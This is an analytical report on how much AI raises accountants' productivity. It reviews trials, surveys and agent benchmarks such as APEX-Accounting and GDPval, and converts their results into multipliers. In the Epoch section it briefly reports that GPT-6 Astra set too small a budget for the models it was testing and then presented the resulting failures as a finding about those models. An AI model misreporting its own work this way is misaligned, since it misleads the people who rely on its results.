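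The BCG Henderson Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, ran an experiment with scholars from Boston University and OpenAI's economics team and concluded that workers can use AI to complete tasks beyond their current abilities. A productivity multiplier can't measure that gain, because the worker's output without AI would be close to zero. At a small accounting firm, a bookkeeper might draft tax research that the firm used to buy from outside, but the firm would still need somebody who could tell whether the research was right.

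### Who gains, and who notices mistakes

In the early trials, the weakest performers gained the most. Among BCG's consultants, quality on the product assignment rose by about 43% in the bottom half and 17% in the top half. The weakest students in Choi and colleagues' trial also improved the most in quality, but fast and slow students saved about the same amount of time. In Slovakia, Marsal and Perkowski found that less skilled staff gained mostly in quality and more skilled staff mostly in efficiency. Since a multiplier is based on hours at equal quality, it would mostly reflect the skilled staff's gains, while a manager might see the bigger change in the juniors' work.

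In late 2025, Cruces and colleagues asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to reply to a boss's email by diagnosing a business problem from several documents. Without AI, the more educated participants scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the less educated ones. With an assistant based on GPT-4.1, the gap shrank to 0.14. Participants who relied heavily on the assistant did well even if they put in little effort. But when everyone then answered questions without AI, heavy users did much better only if they had also worked hard on the task. A manager who reads only the finished work would therefore have trouble telling which juniors understand it.

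Skill matters more when the AI is wrong. In a trial with 349 Korean undergraduates that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues review, ChatGPT lowered mathematics scores, most of all among weaker students, who couldn't spot its mistakes. In another trial, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with help from a model that was more accurate than about three-quarters of them. The help slowed them down without improving their diagnoses on average, so their productivity multiplier was below 1. Like the radiologists, an accountant reviewing an AI's reconciliation has to decide in each case whether to trust their own judgment or the AI's.

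Checking AI's work may be a separate skill from knowing the subject. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) describes a trial in which 179 students, mostly engineers, studied language models for three days, using either ChatGPT or other resources. Grades and prior knowledge didn't predict who gained from ChatGPT. Students who were good at prompting it and verifying its answers gained a lot, while those who were bad at both gained little or did worse. Giving beginners an outline of what to study made their results more even. The trial measured learning with an exam, so it is only indirect evidence about output at work.

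Strong performers can also become careless when they use AI. Schwarcz and colleagues found that some of the best students did worse with AI on the more ambiguous legal assignments, and described these students as falling asleep at the wheel.

In a longer trial, junior and expert practicing patent lawyers drafted and critiqued parts of patents twice, three months apart. Raters graded the work without knowing who had used AI, according to the trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*. AI improved the drafts. In a later task without AI, only the senior lawyers did better than the control group, according to the summary in *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026). The juniors' average score didn't rise, but more of them did either poorly or well. The researchers concluded that AI helped some juniors learn faster and replaced learning for others. Accounting firms need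 juniors who learn, because their future reviewers will come from that group.

### From a task to a job

A trial can establish that AI caused a gain on a defined task, but a job contains many tasks, and researchers tend to pick ones that take no more than an hour and come with all the necessary materials. Over 70% of the experiments that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed used simple, well-defined tasks. Responding to criticism on Leiter Reports (2026), a philosophy blog, the Gemini trial's researchers conceded that partners don't usually give associates the source materials or tell them how to use AI, and a restaurant's bookkeeper rarely starts with a complete file either.

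The gain for the week is therefore much smaller than the gain on the task. If an accountant spends 10 of 40 hours reading documents, applying the Irish bank's multiplier of 1.52 to those hours gives a multiplier of only 1.09 for the week.

Participants also face no consequences for their mistakes. Understanding AI's *AI is just starting to change the legal profession* reports that litigators save less time with AI than corporate lawyers do, because they check its output more carefully, knowing that an opponent will exploit any error. A tax position that an examiner may challenge is more like litigation, and an internal monthly report is more like corporate work. An experiment with no examiner and no client to lose therefore probably overstates the gain more for the tax position than for the report.

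Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put the productivity gain from AI at 20–60% in controlled trials (a multiplier of 1.2 to 1.6) and 15–30% in field experiments (1.15 to 1.3). One of the field experiments, in a call center, found a 15% gain. *The impact of GenAI on jobs and work organization*, a research brief, reports that firms that adopted Microsoft's Copilot saved time on email and documents but showed few signs of deeper change in how they worked.

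Working for the same clients every month could raise or lower the gain from AI. Suppose a bookkeeper spends three hours setting up an AI tool with a restaurant's suppliers and accounts, and then saves one hour a month. A trial that covered only the first month would record a loss of two hours, but over a full year the bookkeeper would save nine. But a bookkeeper who has known the restaurant for years is already quick without AI, so the tool may save them less time. In most trials the material was new to everyone, and a tool that reads and summarizes helps most with new material.

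The main reason to think the trials understate what is possible now is that they used older models, from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since replaced. Midwest Frontier AI, a consultancy that advises law firms, makes the same complaint about academic research in general, and argues that studies of how people use AI stay useful for longer than studies of what AI can't do. By that standard, GPT-4's failure on the BCG recommendation is weak evidence about current models. The consultants' failure to notice it is more worrying, because better models make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes aren't necessarily easier to spot.

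Better models may not save much more time if people use them in the same way. Quality improved more in the law trial with o1-preview than in the one with GPT-4, but the time savings were similar, at 12–28% with o1-preview and 22% with GPT-4. The comparison is rough because the assignments differed. One possible explanation is that much of the remaining time goes to reading, prompting and editing. In all of these trials people worked alongside an assistant, and none tested an agent that could prepare a month's books on its own and return them to an accountant for review.

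## Accountants who use AI software compared with those who do not

Those trials used files chosen by researchers. To study accountants with real clients, Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT surveyed 277 accountants and analyzed the books of 79 small and mid-sized companies. Their study, *Human + AI in Accounting*, came out as a working paper in 2025 and in the *Journal of Accounting Research* in 2026. Its best-known result is that accountants who use generative AI support 55% more clients a week than those who don't. Based on the study's figures on working time, the productivity multiplier seems closer to 1.1 than to the 1.55 implied by that difference.

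### How Choi and Xie made the comparison

Choi and Xie worked with an unnamed San Francisco company that builds and licenses accounting software. The software uses large language models to sort transactions into accounts and process documents under an accountant's supervision, according to Resourceful Finance Pro's *AI in Accounting*. Nine of the 277 accountants worked for the partner company, and nearly all the others used its software, according to the blog post *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025).

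The accountants answered surveys in November 2024 and March 2025, in which they described three consecutive workweeks. Most of them used AI lightly. About 10% used it daily and another 10% had never tried it, according to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*. Journal of Accountancy's *Calculating AI’s impact on CPAs* lists the main differences between users and non-users. The AI users:

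- supported 55% more clients a week
- reported 21% more billable hours
- moved about 8.5% of their time from data entry to work such as client communication and quality checks
- closed the month's books 7.5 days sooner
- kept more detailed ledgers, with 12% more accounts in use

Choi and Xie (2024) originally planned a randomized trial, registered as *Generative AI in Financial Reporting*. In the revised registration, they rely mainly on the partner company's data and acknowledge that the accounting firms in it chose to use AI. Because AI was not randomly assigned, the comparison is open to a selection effect, a bias that arises when the people who adopt AI differ from those who don't.

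### Why 55% more clients isn't a multiplier of 1.55

To serve 55% more clients in the same hours, an accountant has to spend 35% less time on each, which saves 14 hours in a 40-hour week. The time that moved out of data entry was 8.5% of the week, or 3.4 hours, which Choi and Xie round to 3.5. Freeing that much time gives a multiplier of 1/(1 − 0.085), or 1.09. Even this may be too high for a typical user, because *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* reports that the working paper's 8.5-point figure is for extensive users.

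On the other hand, the 3.4 hours could leave out savings on other tasks. If AI sped up data entry, emails and reports by the same factor, each would still take the same share of the week. Suppose accountants without AI spend 30% of their time on data entry, and those with AI really do serve 55% more clients in the same hours. The AI users would then spend 54% less time per client on data entry and 28% less on everything else. AI might save that much on emails and reports, but everything else also includes talking to clients and checking their books, and Choi and Xie believe AI lets accountants do more of both.

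Longer hours could explain part of the gap. AI users reported 21% more billable hours, so they supported only 1.28 times as many clients per billable hour as non-users. Choi and Xie think AI turned unproductive time into client work, according to CFO Dive. If they are right, some of the extra billing is a real gain, but if AI users just worked longer weeks, it is overtime. Even if all the extra billing counts as a gain, adding the 9% from data entry gives a multiplier of only 1.32.

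Longer weeks would also make the data-entry figure misleading. If a bookkeeper who spends 10 of 40 hours on data entry adds 10 hours of client calls, data entry falls from 25% of the week to 20% but still takes 10 hours.

The study counts the clients an accountant supports each week, and that number can rise without the firm gaining clients. CFO Brew's *Accountants are benefitting from AI* (2025) reports that the AI users did not have significantly more unique clients overall. Suppose two accountants have 12 clients each. The one without AI works on 4 of them a week, and the one with AI works on 6, returning to each client more often. The second accountant supports 50% more clients a week, but the firm has the same 12 clients to bill. The AI users could still have had somewhat more clients, since a difference that isn't statistically significant may be real.

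The accountants who used AI may have had smaller clients. A food truck with 60 transactions a month takes less time than a restaurant with 600, so an accountant with many food trucks will support more clients a week with or without AI. Having more clients could also lead a firm to adopt AI, because a firm that gains clients faster than it can hire has a strong reason to try it. Its accountants would then have been supporting many clients before they used AI.

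Nearly all the respondents used the same company's software, so the gap probably doesn't come from some having modern software while others work in spreadsheets. But accountants who buy AI-based software are likely to be more enthusiastic about AI than the profession as a whole. Most of the study's evidence about AI's effect on the books also comes from one product, whose maker supplied the data.

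### Closing the books a week sooner

Accountants without AI took about 21.6 days to close a month's books, and those with AI took about 14.1. These are turnaround times, not working times, so their ratio of 1.53 is not a productivity multiplier, even though it is close to the 1.55 that the 55% suggests.

The restaurant's books in the earlier example take 8 hours of work, 6 to prepare and 2 to check. A cut of 7.5 days is about five working days, or 40 hours, which is more than the whole job takes. Most of the three weeks must therefore be spent waiting, either for the client's documents or for the accountant to finish other clients' books. If software codes transactions as they arrive, they don't pile up until the end of the month, and the close can finish days earlier even if the accountant saves only an hour or two.

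The owner still benefits. A restaurant owner who learns on the 14th instead of the 22nd that food costs have jumped can change suppliers a week sooner.

The more detailed ledgers are weak evidence of better quality. A ledger that used 50 accounts would now use 56. Murray gives the example of splitting payroll into bonuses, benefits and meals, which makes the accounts easier to analyze. But the number of accounts doesn't show whether each transaction is in the right one. For example, software may add an account for client entertainment and wrongly book staff meals to it. According to CFO Brew, Choi and Xie write that AI's ability to improve reporting quality depends on good data, error management and careful supervision.

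### When the software is unsure

The partner company's software gives each suggestion a confidence score that estimates its reliability. Experienced accountants tended to step in when the score was low. Less experienced ones sometimes accepted low-confidence suggestions and sometimes underused the software, so they gained less, according to CFO Dive.

Suppose the software marks 50 of a month's 1,000 transactions as uncertain, and ten of those are wrong. An accountant who checks those 50 finds all ten errors, perhaps in an hour. One who accepts all the software's entries passes the ten errors on to the reviewer. One who distrusts the software and codes all 1,000 by hand may avoid the errors but saves no time.

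*Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* reports that accountants with one standard deviation more experience used AI 6% more for categorizing transactions and 3% less for accruals. Accruals are entries that record a cost in the month it belongs to, as with the restaurant's insurance premium. A wrong category is usually easy to fix, whereas an accrual often requires knowing about a bill that hasn't arrived.

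In most of the early trials, the weakest performers gained the most, the opposite of what Choi and Xie found. The tasks probably explain the difference. A beginner could do well by handing in ChatGPT's press release almost unchanged, but a bookkeeper has to decide, line by line, whether the software is right, as the radiologists did with their X-rays.

Even experienced accountants tended to follow the AI when it suggested different categories for an uncertain transaction, which worried Choi and Xie, according to MIT Sloan. In the survey, 62% of the accountants said they were concerned about errors, and one described a need for "constant review and validation", but concern evidently doesn't always lead people to check the AI's work.

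### The pilot experiment

Choi and Xie also ran a small experiment that avoids the selection effect. They randomly assigned AI assistance to some participants, who categorized transactions faster and more accurately than those without it. In the registered plan for the full experiment, a coin flip would decide which accountants got AI, with 50 in each group, and the tasks would include reconciliation as well as categorization.

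The pilot is better evidence than the survey that AI causes a gain, but categorizing transactions is only part of the job. If data entry takes 30% of the week, as in the example above, software that did all of it instantly would give a multiplier of at most 1/(1 − 0.3), or 1.43. So even fully automating this task couldn't account for 55% more clients.

### Time savings that accountants report

Most other figures on accountants' time savings come from surveys by companies that sell software to accountants. The Access Group, which sells accounting practice software and advertises *The 2026 State of AI in Accounting report* on the same site, had a research company survey 434 Australian accountants, bookkeepers and other accounting professionals. The survey ran from mid-September to mid-November 2025, according to *Accounting firms' AI investments moving beyond 'just clerical tasks'* (Doraisamy,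 2026).

In that survey, 37% said AI saved them at least 30 minutes a day, and another 26% said 15 to 30 minutes (McNamara, 2026, *Productivity and efficiency boom, but AI yet to impact firm growth*). Saving 30 minutes in an eight-hour day gives a productivity multiplier of 1.07. The Access Group values that half hour at about $13,750 a year, based on 125 hours at $110 each. A firm earns that amount only if it sells every hour it saves, and 46% of firms reported no change in their ability to deliver services at scale.

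Tse, a journalist at the trade site Accountants Daily, reports that 59% of high-growth firms used the time they saved to attract new clients, while 61% of conservative-growth firms used it for personal time and work-life balance.

Karbon, another software vendor, reports a larger average saving in *The State of AI in Accounting 2026*, of 60 minutes a day among 593 respondents in October 2025, a multiplier of 1.14. Karbon warns that its respondents tend to come from more progressive firms, and at least 48% of them use its product. About half were partners, directors or owners, and only 20% were accountants, bookkeepers and others who do the work directly. Karbon found the people closest to the work more skeptical, and thinks this is because they see more of AI's mistakes and spend more time validating its output.

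The respondents also estimated the savings themselves. For the previous year's edition, Karbon asked, "How much time do you estimate AI saved you per day at work?", according to Accounting Today's *AI trust gap between leaders and staff remains*. These estimates may be too high, because it is easier to remember the time AI saved on one email than the time spent correcting another. The most common use in the 2026 survey was writing and editing emails, at 77%, so much of the reported saving may have little to do with bookkeeping. Only 18% of respondents said AI had improved their workload and satisfaction, according to Karbon Magazine's *AI is giving accountants back 1 hour a day*.

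A study by researchers with no product to sell gives a much lower figure. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2023 and 2024 and linked the answers to employment records. The 11 occupations they studied included accountants, according to FlowingData (2025). The average time saving was 3%, a multiplier of 1.03. Chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation. A later version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, again finds no effect on either and rules out effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch.

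The 3% is an average across all 11 occupations, and the surveys asked about chatbots, not accounting software, so it may understate how much time a bookkeeper could save with specialized tools. The table converts each saving into a multiplier, assuming that people work eight hours a day and fill the saved time with equally good work.

| Source | Group | Time saved | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
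| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workers in 11 occupations | 3% | 1.03 |
| McNamara, on The Access Group's vendor survey | The 37% with the largest savings | At least 30 minutes a day | 1.07 or more |
| *Human + AI in Accounting* | Extensive AI users | 3.4 hours a week | 1.09 |
| Karbon (vendor survey) | Self-described beginners | 48 minutes a day | 1.11 |
| Karbon (vendor survey) | All respondents | 60 minutes a day | 1.14 |
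| Karbon (vendor survey) | Self-described advanced users | 82 minutes a day | 1.21 |

### Heavy users and light users

An average could hide a few accountants with very large gains. In Karbon's survey, advanced users reported saving 1.7 times as much time as beginners, but their multiplier was still only 1.21. Both groups' savings had grown by only about 4% from the year before, when beginners reported saving 46 minutes and advanced users 79, even though the tools had improved. Respondents rated their own skill, and enthusiasts may overestimate both their skill and the time they save. People at firms that offer AI training reported saving 28% more time than people at other firms, though a firm that pays for training probably differs in other ways too.

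Records of the prompts people type are harder to exaggerate than their own accounts of how they use AI. Three accounting professors at the University of Texas at Austin studied more than 1.4 million prompts that 2,500 employees of KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, wrote over eight months. Nearly 90% of the employees used AI regularly, but only about 5% used it in a highly sophisticated way (Hallman, Kowaleski and colleagues, *Generative AI and Accounting*).

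The sophisticated users wrote more detailed first prompts, kept refining the answers, and switched between models to suit the task. They also gave AI whole multistep jobs, with objectives, constraints and a definition of success. To find out why a restaurant's food costs rose, an ordinary user might paste in the total and ask for an explanation. A sophisticated user might supply three months of invoices and tell the AI to separate price increases from larger orders and check its own arithmetic.

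Hallman and colleagues conclude that how often people use AI is a poor indicator of productivity. Junior employees were more likely to use it for personal tasks, and employees above manager level were overrepresented among sophisticated users. That fits Choi and Xie's finding that experienced accountants gain more from AI, but senior staff may also have more of the open-ended work that suits long exchanges with it.

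The KPMG study provides limited evidence about accountants' output. It covered the firm's back-office operations, according to KPMG's *Sophisticated AI collaboration*, a page that also offers to help other companies with their AI workforces. The researchers used OpenAI's o1 model to evaluate people's conversations with AI, according to Digital Today, so they measured how people worked with AI rather than how much they produced.

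Even if the sophisticated users do produce far more, 5% of the staff can't raise a firm's average by much. If they had a multiplier of 2 and everyone else had 1.1, the firm's average would be about 1.15. With everyone else still at 1.1, the 5% would need a multiplier of about 9 to raise the average to 1.5.

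## Tests of AI agents closing the books on their own

In the trials and surveys so far, a person did the work and AI helped. Multipliers of 3 or more depend on agents that prepare the work alone, and on how often those agents get it right. In the earlier example, a restaurant's monthly books took 6 hours to prepare and 2 to check, so an agent that never made a mistake would give a multiplier of 4. When the agent gets the books wrong, the accountant spends 2 hours checking them, 6 preparing them by hand and 2 checking them again, for a total of 10. If the agent gets a fraction q of the books right, each client takes an average of 2 + 8(1 − q) hours.

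| Share of books the agent gets right | Hours per client | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8 | 1 |
| 50% | 6 | 1.33 |
| 75% | 4 | 2 |
| 90% | 2.8 | 2.86 |
| 100% | 2 | 4 |

In this calculation, an agent that gets the books right one time in four saves no time. In practice, an accountant would correct many faulty books instead of redoing them, which would raise the multipliers in the upper rows. But the calculation also assumes that two hours of checking is always enough to find any mistakes.

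### One company's books for a year

In 2025, Penrose, a team of AI researchers in New York, published AccountingBench, an early test of agents closing the books. Penrose gave popular models a year of financial data from a real subscription software company with millions of dollars in revenue. It asked them to close the books month by month and compared their figures with a human CPA's. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the CPA's, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*. The results got worse as the year went on.

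Even a 1% error can be a lot in accounting, since it comes to $20,000 on a balance of $2 million. Mistakes also carry over, because one month's closing balances are the next month's opening balances. If an agent leaves an unexplained $400 difference between the ledger and the bank statement in January, it starts February with a ledger that is already wrong and has to separate the old difference from any new ones.

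A reviewer who corrected the books every month would prevent this. AccountingBench measures what happens when nobody checks the books for a year, which few firms would allow. Newer models have also replaced the ones Penrose tested.

### What APEX-Accounting asks of an agent

Mercor and Ramp released a much larger test, APEX-Accounting, in July 2026. Mercor, whose three-person finance team appears in Rillet's advertising, also recruits professionals to write tests and training data for AI models. Ramp sells finance software. For the test, 42 accounting experts with a median of 11 years' experience built ten fictional companies (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026, *APEX-Accounting*). Each company is at the end of a month and has its own ledger, spreadsheets and PDFs. The experts planted contradictions in these files for an accountant to find.

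Each company has 16 tasks, for a total of 160. Of these, 61 are reconciliations and 45 involve accruals and the schedules that support them. Another 28 require explaining why actual figures differ from a budget or an earlier month, and 26 are data entry. These tasks are much closer to a bookkeeper's monthly work than those in earlier tests. OpenAI's GDPval, for example, covers many occupations but has only five tasks for accountants and auditors in its public set.

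The agent receives a short request like one a manager might send, with no list of files and no method. It has to find and read 7.5 files on average, and it can use accounting software, spreadsheets, email and code. An AI judge then marks its written answer against criteria that the accountants wrote in advance. A typical task has about 14 pass-or-fail criteria, such as stating the correct total for an account. Benchek and colleagues found that the judge agreed with the majority view of three human experts on 97% of 1,687 criteria.

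People can do these tasks. As a quality check, Mercor gave 20 of them to independent experts who had never seen them. The experts' answers matched the reference answers on 19 of the 20 tasks and on 273 of 276 criteria.

### Solving a task once and solving it every time

Benchek and colleagues ran nine models on every task eight times, about 11,500 runs in total. They report four different scores:

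| Model | Criteria met | Tasks solved on a single try | Solved at least once in eight tries | Solved all eight times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 56.4% | 9.5% | 20.1% | 1.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 52.6% | 7.7% | 21.5% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 51.5% | 8.4% | 17.9% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 48.0% | 4.1% | 13.7% | 0.7% |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 42.7% | 4.0% | 14.5% | 0% |
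| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 40.8% | 4.1% | 13.8% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code (Moonshot) | 37.0% | 2.9% | 11.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 32.4% | 2.6% | 9.4% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5 (Alibaba) | 24.4% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 0% |

The first score gives partial credit. An answer that meets 8 of a task's 14 criteria earns 57%, even if the six it misses include the most important one. In the other three columns, a model solves a task only if its answer meets every criterion.

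The share of tasks a model solves at least once in eight tries measures capability, the most it can do. Muse Spark 1.1 had the highest, at 21.5%. The share solved on all eight tries measures consistency, and GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest, at 2.6%, or about four tasks. On 93 of the 160 tasks, no model succeeded on any try.

Consistency matters more to an accounting firm, because if a model solves a reconciliation in only one try out of eight, someone still has to check the answers to find the right one. That is quick only when a correct answer is easy to verify, as when two balances have to agree.

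Claude Fable 5 solved about 20% of the tasks at least once but only 9.5% on a single try, so it succeeded about half the time on the tasks it could do. If a firm gave it only the jobs it had done correctly before, it would still fail many of them the next month.

Requiring a model to succeed on all eight tries is a severe test. A model that got a task right 90% of the time would pass only about 43% of the time, and many human bookkeepers might not do much better on a hard task. The single-try score is fairer to use in the calculation for the restaurant's books, but at 9.5% it is still well below the 25% needed to break even. A month-end close also consists of several such tasks, so the chance of getting all of them right is lower still. But an accountant could build on a partly correct answer, and Mercor's tasks are harder than most of a normal month's work.

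Kern, Bennett and colleagues (2026) write in *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, the post that launched the test, that the best models "complete just over half of the work that a professional would". That reads too much into the 56.4% score. Every criterion counts equally, whether it takes a minute or an hour to meet, so the score doesn't measure how much of a professional's time the model would save.

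### The missing $23,500

In one of the public sample tasks, a model can meet nearly half the criteria and still fail at the task's main purpose. A fictional Philadelphia law firm is closing its books for December 2024. Law firms often pay costs on a client's behalf and expect the money back. Under this firm's rules, "hard" costs go on the balance sheet as advances to clients, while "soft" costs count as the firm's own expenses. The model had to reconcile the ledger of client advances with the firm's main ledger and check whether the firm had classified each cost correctly.

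Muse Spark 1.1 began sensibly by listing the files, opening the ledger of advances, reading the firm's method for classifying costs, and looking up the bills for a case called Whitfield. The advances ledger and the main ledger both showed a balance of $0.00 for client advances. The model found three transactions, worth $2,950, that the firm had labeled as soft costs instead of hard costs. It concluded that relabeling them was the only correction needed and that the main ledger needed no adjustment.

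But the firm had recorded $23,500 of fees for outside lawyers on the Whitfield case as its own expense instead of as an advance to the client. The accountants had built the task around this error. Both ledgers showed zero because the $23,500 was missing from both, so comparing them could not have revealed the error.

The model found the bills but never opened the document authorizing the firm to recover these costs from the client. Benchek and colleagues therefore class the main failure as incomplete information gathering. They also count a reasoning failure, because the model took the zero balance as evidence that nothing was wrong. The answer met 11 of the 24 criteria, or 46%, and a partner who read it would have wrongly concluded that the reconciliation was fine.

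### Why the agents fail

In most of the failures that Benchek and colleagues examined, the model had the right information and reasoned badly from it. They used an AI judge to sort 74 low-scoring runs by the three best models by type of failure. Reasoning errors were the main problem in 79% of Claude Fable 5's runs, 75% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 59% of Muse Spark 1.1's. None of the 74 failed because the model misused its software. The sample contains only low-scoring runs, so answers that narrowly missed might have a different mix of errors.

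Some mistakes came from misjudging evidence. Claude Fable 5 treated a program director's report as a donor's written authorization and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. Others were errors of method, as when GPT-5.6 Sol subtracted out-of-order rooms from a total of room-nights that should have stayed fixed. In seven cases, a model worked out the right intermediate result and then dropped or contradicted it.

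Different models sometimes made the same mistake. On a task about a new tenant, both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol reported the square footage of the new lease as the total for the whole company. A firm that used one of these models to check the other could have missed the error.

If reasoning is the main problem, better software around the model won't help much. Ramp and Mercor tested this with a second setup, similar to Ramp's own, that lets the model send parts of a task to other agents and blocks pointless repeats of the same step. The average score across eight models rose by 1.2 percentage points. Only Grok 4.5 improved by a statistically significant amount, gaining 7.5 points.

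That experiment left out accounting skills, memory and controls that are part of Stack, Ramp's system for accountants, as Kern and colleagues point out. Products from Basis or Pilot may likewise do better than the bare models, because a vendor can set up its software for one client and correct it every month, while an agent in a test is seeing a fictional company for the first time.

With a limit of $50 per task, Claude Fable 5 spent about $32 per run and Muse Spark 1.1 about $5, and their scores were within four points of each other. At the median pay for American accountants, $32 buys roughly 50 minutes of work and $5 buys 8 minutes. When the limit was $1, Fable 5's score dropped to 11.8% because it ran out of budget before finishing many tasks. A $32 run costs little compared with six hours of an accountant's work, but it would cancel much of the savings on a one-hour reconciliation.

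### Scores in November 2026

Newer models do much better. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led the leaderboard in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, meeting 71.5% of criteria. Gemini 4 Carbon met 70.7% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 met 70.4%. Each score has a margin of error of nearly 5 points, so the three are effectively tied.

The 71.5% can't be compared directly with July's 56.4%, because Mercor has changed the test. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* now lists 100 tasks instead of 160 and averages four runs per task instead of three. The judge also penalizes answers that hedge by offering several alternatives. That penalty would lower scores, but dropping 60 tasks could have raised or lowered them.

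Still, the changes probably can't explain most of the improvement. Google's model in the July test, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met 32.4% of the criteria, less than half the share that Gemini 4 Argon meets now.

An agent that scores 71.5% misses about four criteria on an average task. Mercor says the best models fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try, and that the gap between tasks solved at least once and tasks solved every time widens with each attempt. It gives no percentages for either claim, so July's 2.6% remains the last stated figure for tasks solved all eight times. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested then, so today's figure is probably higher.

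### How hard and how realistic the tasks are

Mercor chose tasks that models did badly on. The accountants originally wrote 599 candidate tasks, but leading models scored so well on them that the results barely distinguished the models. Benchek and colleagues then ranked the companies by how three models did on each company's 16 hardest tasks, and kept the ten with the lowest scores. So the 56.4% applies to difficult work, and an agent would do better on the easier tasks that Mercor left out.

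The easiest company that passed this filter became the public sample set. Claude Fable 5 met 67.9% of the criteria there, 11.5 percentage points more than on the main test. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the three models used for the filtering, which may have made its July score slightly too low and Google's later gain slightly too large.

In other ways the test is easier than real work. Benchek and colleagues removed 24 tasks in which the right response was to ask a question or refuse, so an agent can assume that the files contain everything it needs. The restaurant's bookkeeper often has to ask the owner for missing information, such as what a $900 cash withdrawal was for. An agent that guesses instead of asking could produce tidy books that contain an error. Each task also stands alone, so a mistake in one doesn't affect the next, unlike in AccountingBench.

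APEX-Accounting covers only bookkeeping and the monthly close. It leaves out tax returns, audits, groups of companies, foreign currencies and reports for outsiders. Some of that work probably needs more judgment than the tasks it tests, and every model scored lowest on accruals and schedules, the test category that depends most on judgment (Gemini 3.1 Pro scored equally low on data entry). That fits Choi and Xie's finding that experienced accountants used AI slightly less for accruals than their less experienced colleagues did.

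Both makers benefit commercially when models fail their tests, just as Rillet and its investor benefit from a tenfold gain. Mercor sells training data to AI developers, and Benchek and colleagues conclude that progress will come mainly from better models, including through training specific to accounting. Ramp sells a product that it says can do more than a model alone. Mercor keeps the main tasks private so that developers can't train on them, but it has published the ten sample tasks and its testing software, so outsiders can at least check how the grading works.

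### Epoch AI tests models on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran a similar test using its own staff's work. The work was research, not accounting, but Epoch judged it as a firm would, by whether it was good enough to accept from an employee. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round, held in October 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks, including graphic design, short research reports and analysis of AI data centers. Each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much context as a new hire would get, and made one attempt at each task without human help.

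The two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) warns that this doesn't mean 65% of the work is ready to automate. The models may have met the easier requirements, and Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. A person still had to find and fix each mistake.

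In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models, when its own setup had caused them. As with the law firm's zero balance, the agent trusted a number without checking how it was produced.

Epoch tested six models again in November, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Hong's 2026 article *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of them met the employee standard, not even the two that top Epoch's index of benchmark scores. A firm therefore can't assume that a model with a top benchmark score is ready to work unaided.

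Epoch's test is small, and its staff set the standard for work that might replace their own. But they have also partly automated one step, making a basic chart. Hong and colleagues removed that task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Removing it lowers the average score, because the published results leave out the one job on which AI was already saving the staff time.

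## How much of the gain review takes back

The hours people spend checking AI's work limit the multiplier. OpenAI's researchers have estimated those hours for 44 occupations, including accountants and auditors.

For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built 1,320 tasks from their own work. OpenAI published 220 of them, five per occupation. Other professionals from the same occupation compared unlabeled deliverables from an AI model and a human expert. The win rate is how often they preferred the AI's.

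### The formula

The public tasks take an expert 404 minutes on average, or almost seven hours, by the experts' own estimates. Reviewing a deliverable takes 109 minutes, based on how long graders spent on a task the first time they saw it. Patwardhan and colleagues then imagined an expert who gives the task to a model, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough:

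expected time = model time + review time + (1 − win rate) × human time

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task and had a win rate of 39%. Including 109 minutes of review and the expert's 404 minutes to redo each failed task, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, and the multiplier is 1.12. Before review, GPT-5 was 90 times faster than the expert. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) reported a figure of roughly 100 times for leading models and noted that this left out human oversight.

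The expert could also ask the model to try again, and review each attempt until one is good enough. With GPT-5 that takes about 2.6 attempts on average, or 291 minutes, for a multiplier of 1.39. The paper gives the same figures for three older OpenAI models:

| Model | Win rate | Before review | One try, then by hand | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
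| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-4o was the fastest of the four models, but using it would have slowed the expert down. Reviewing a draft takes 27% as long as doing the task (109/404), so a model's drafts have to beat the expert's on more than 27% of tasks to save any time.

### Newer models and the ceiling

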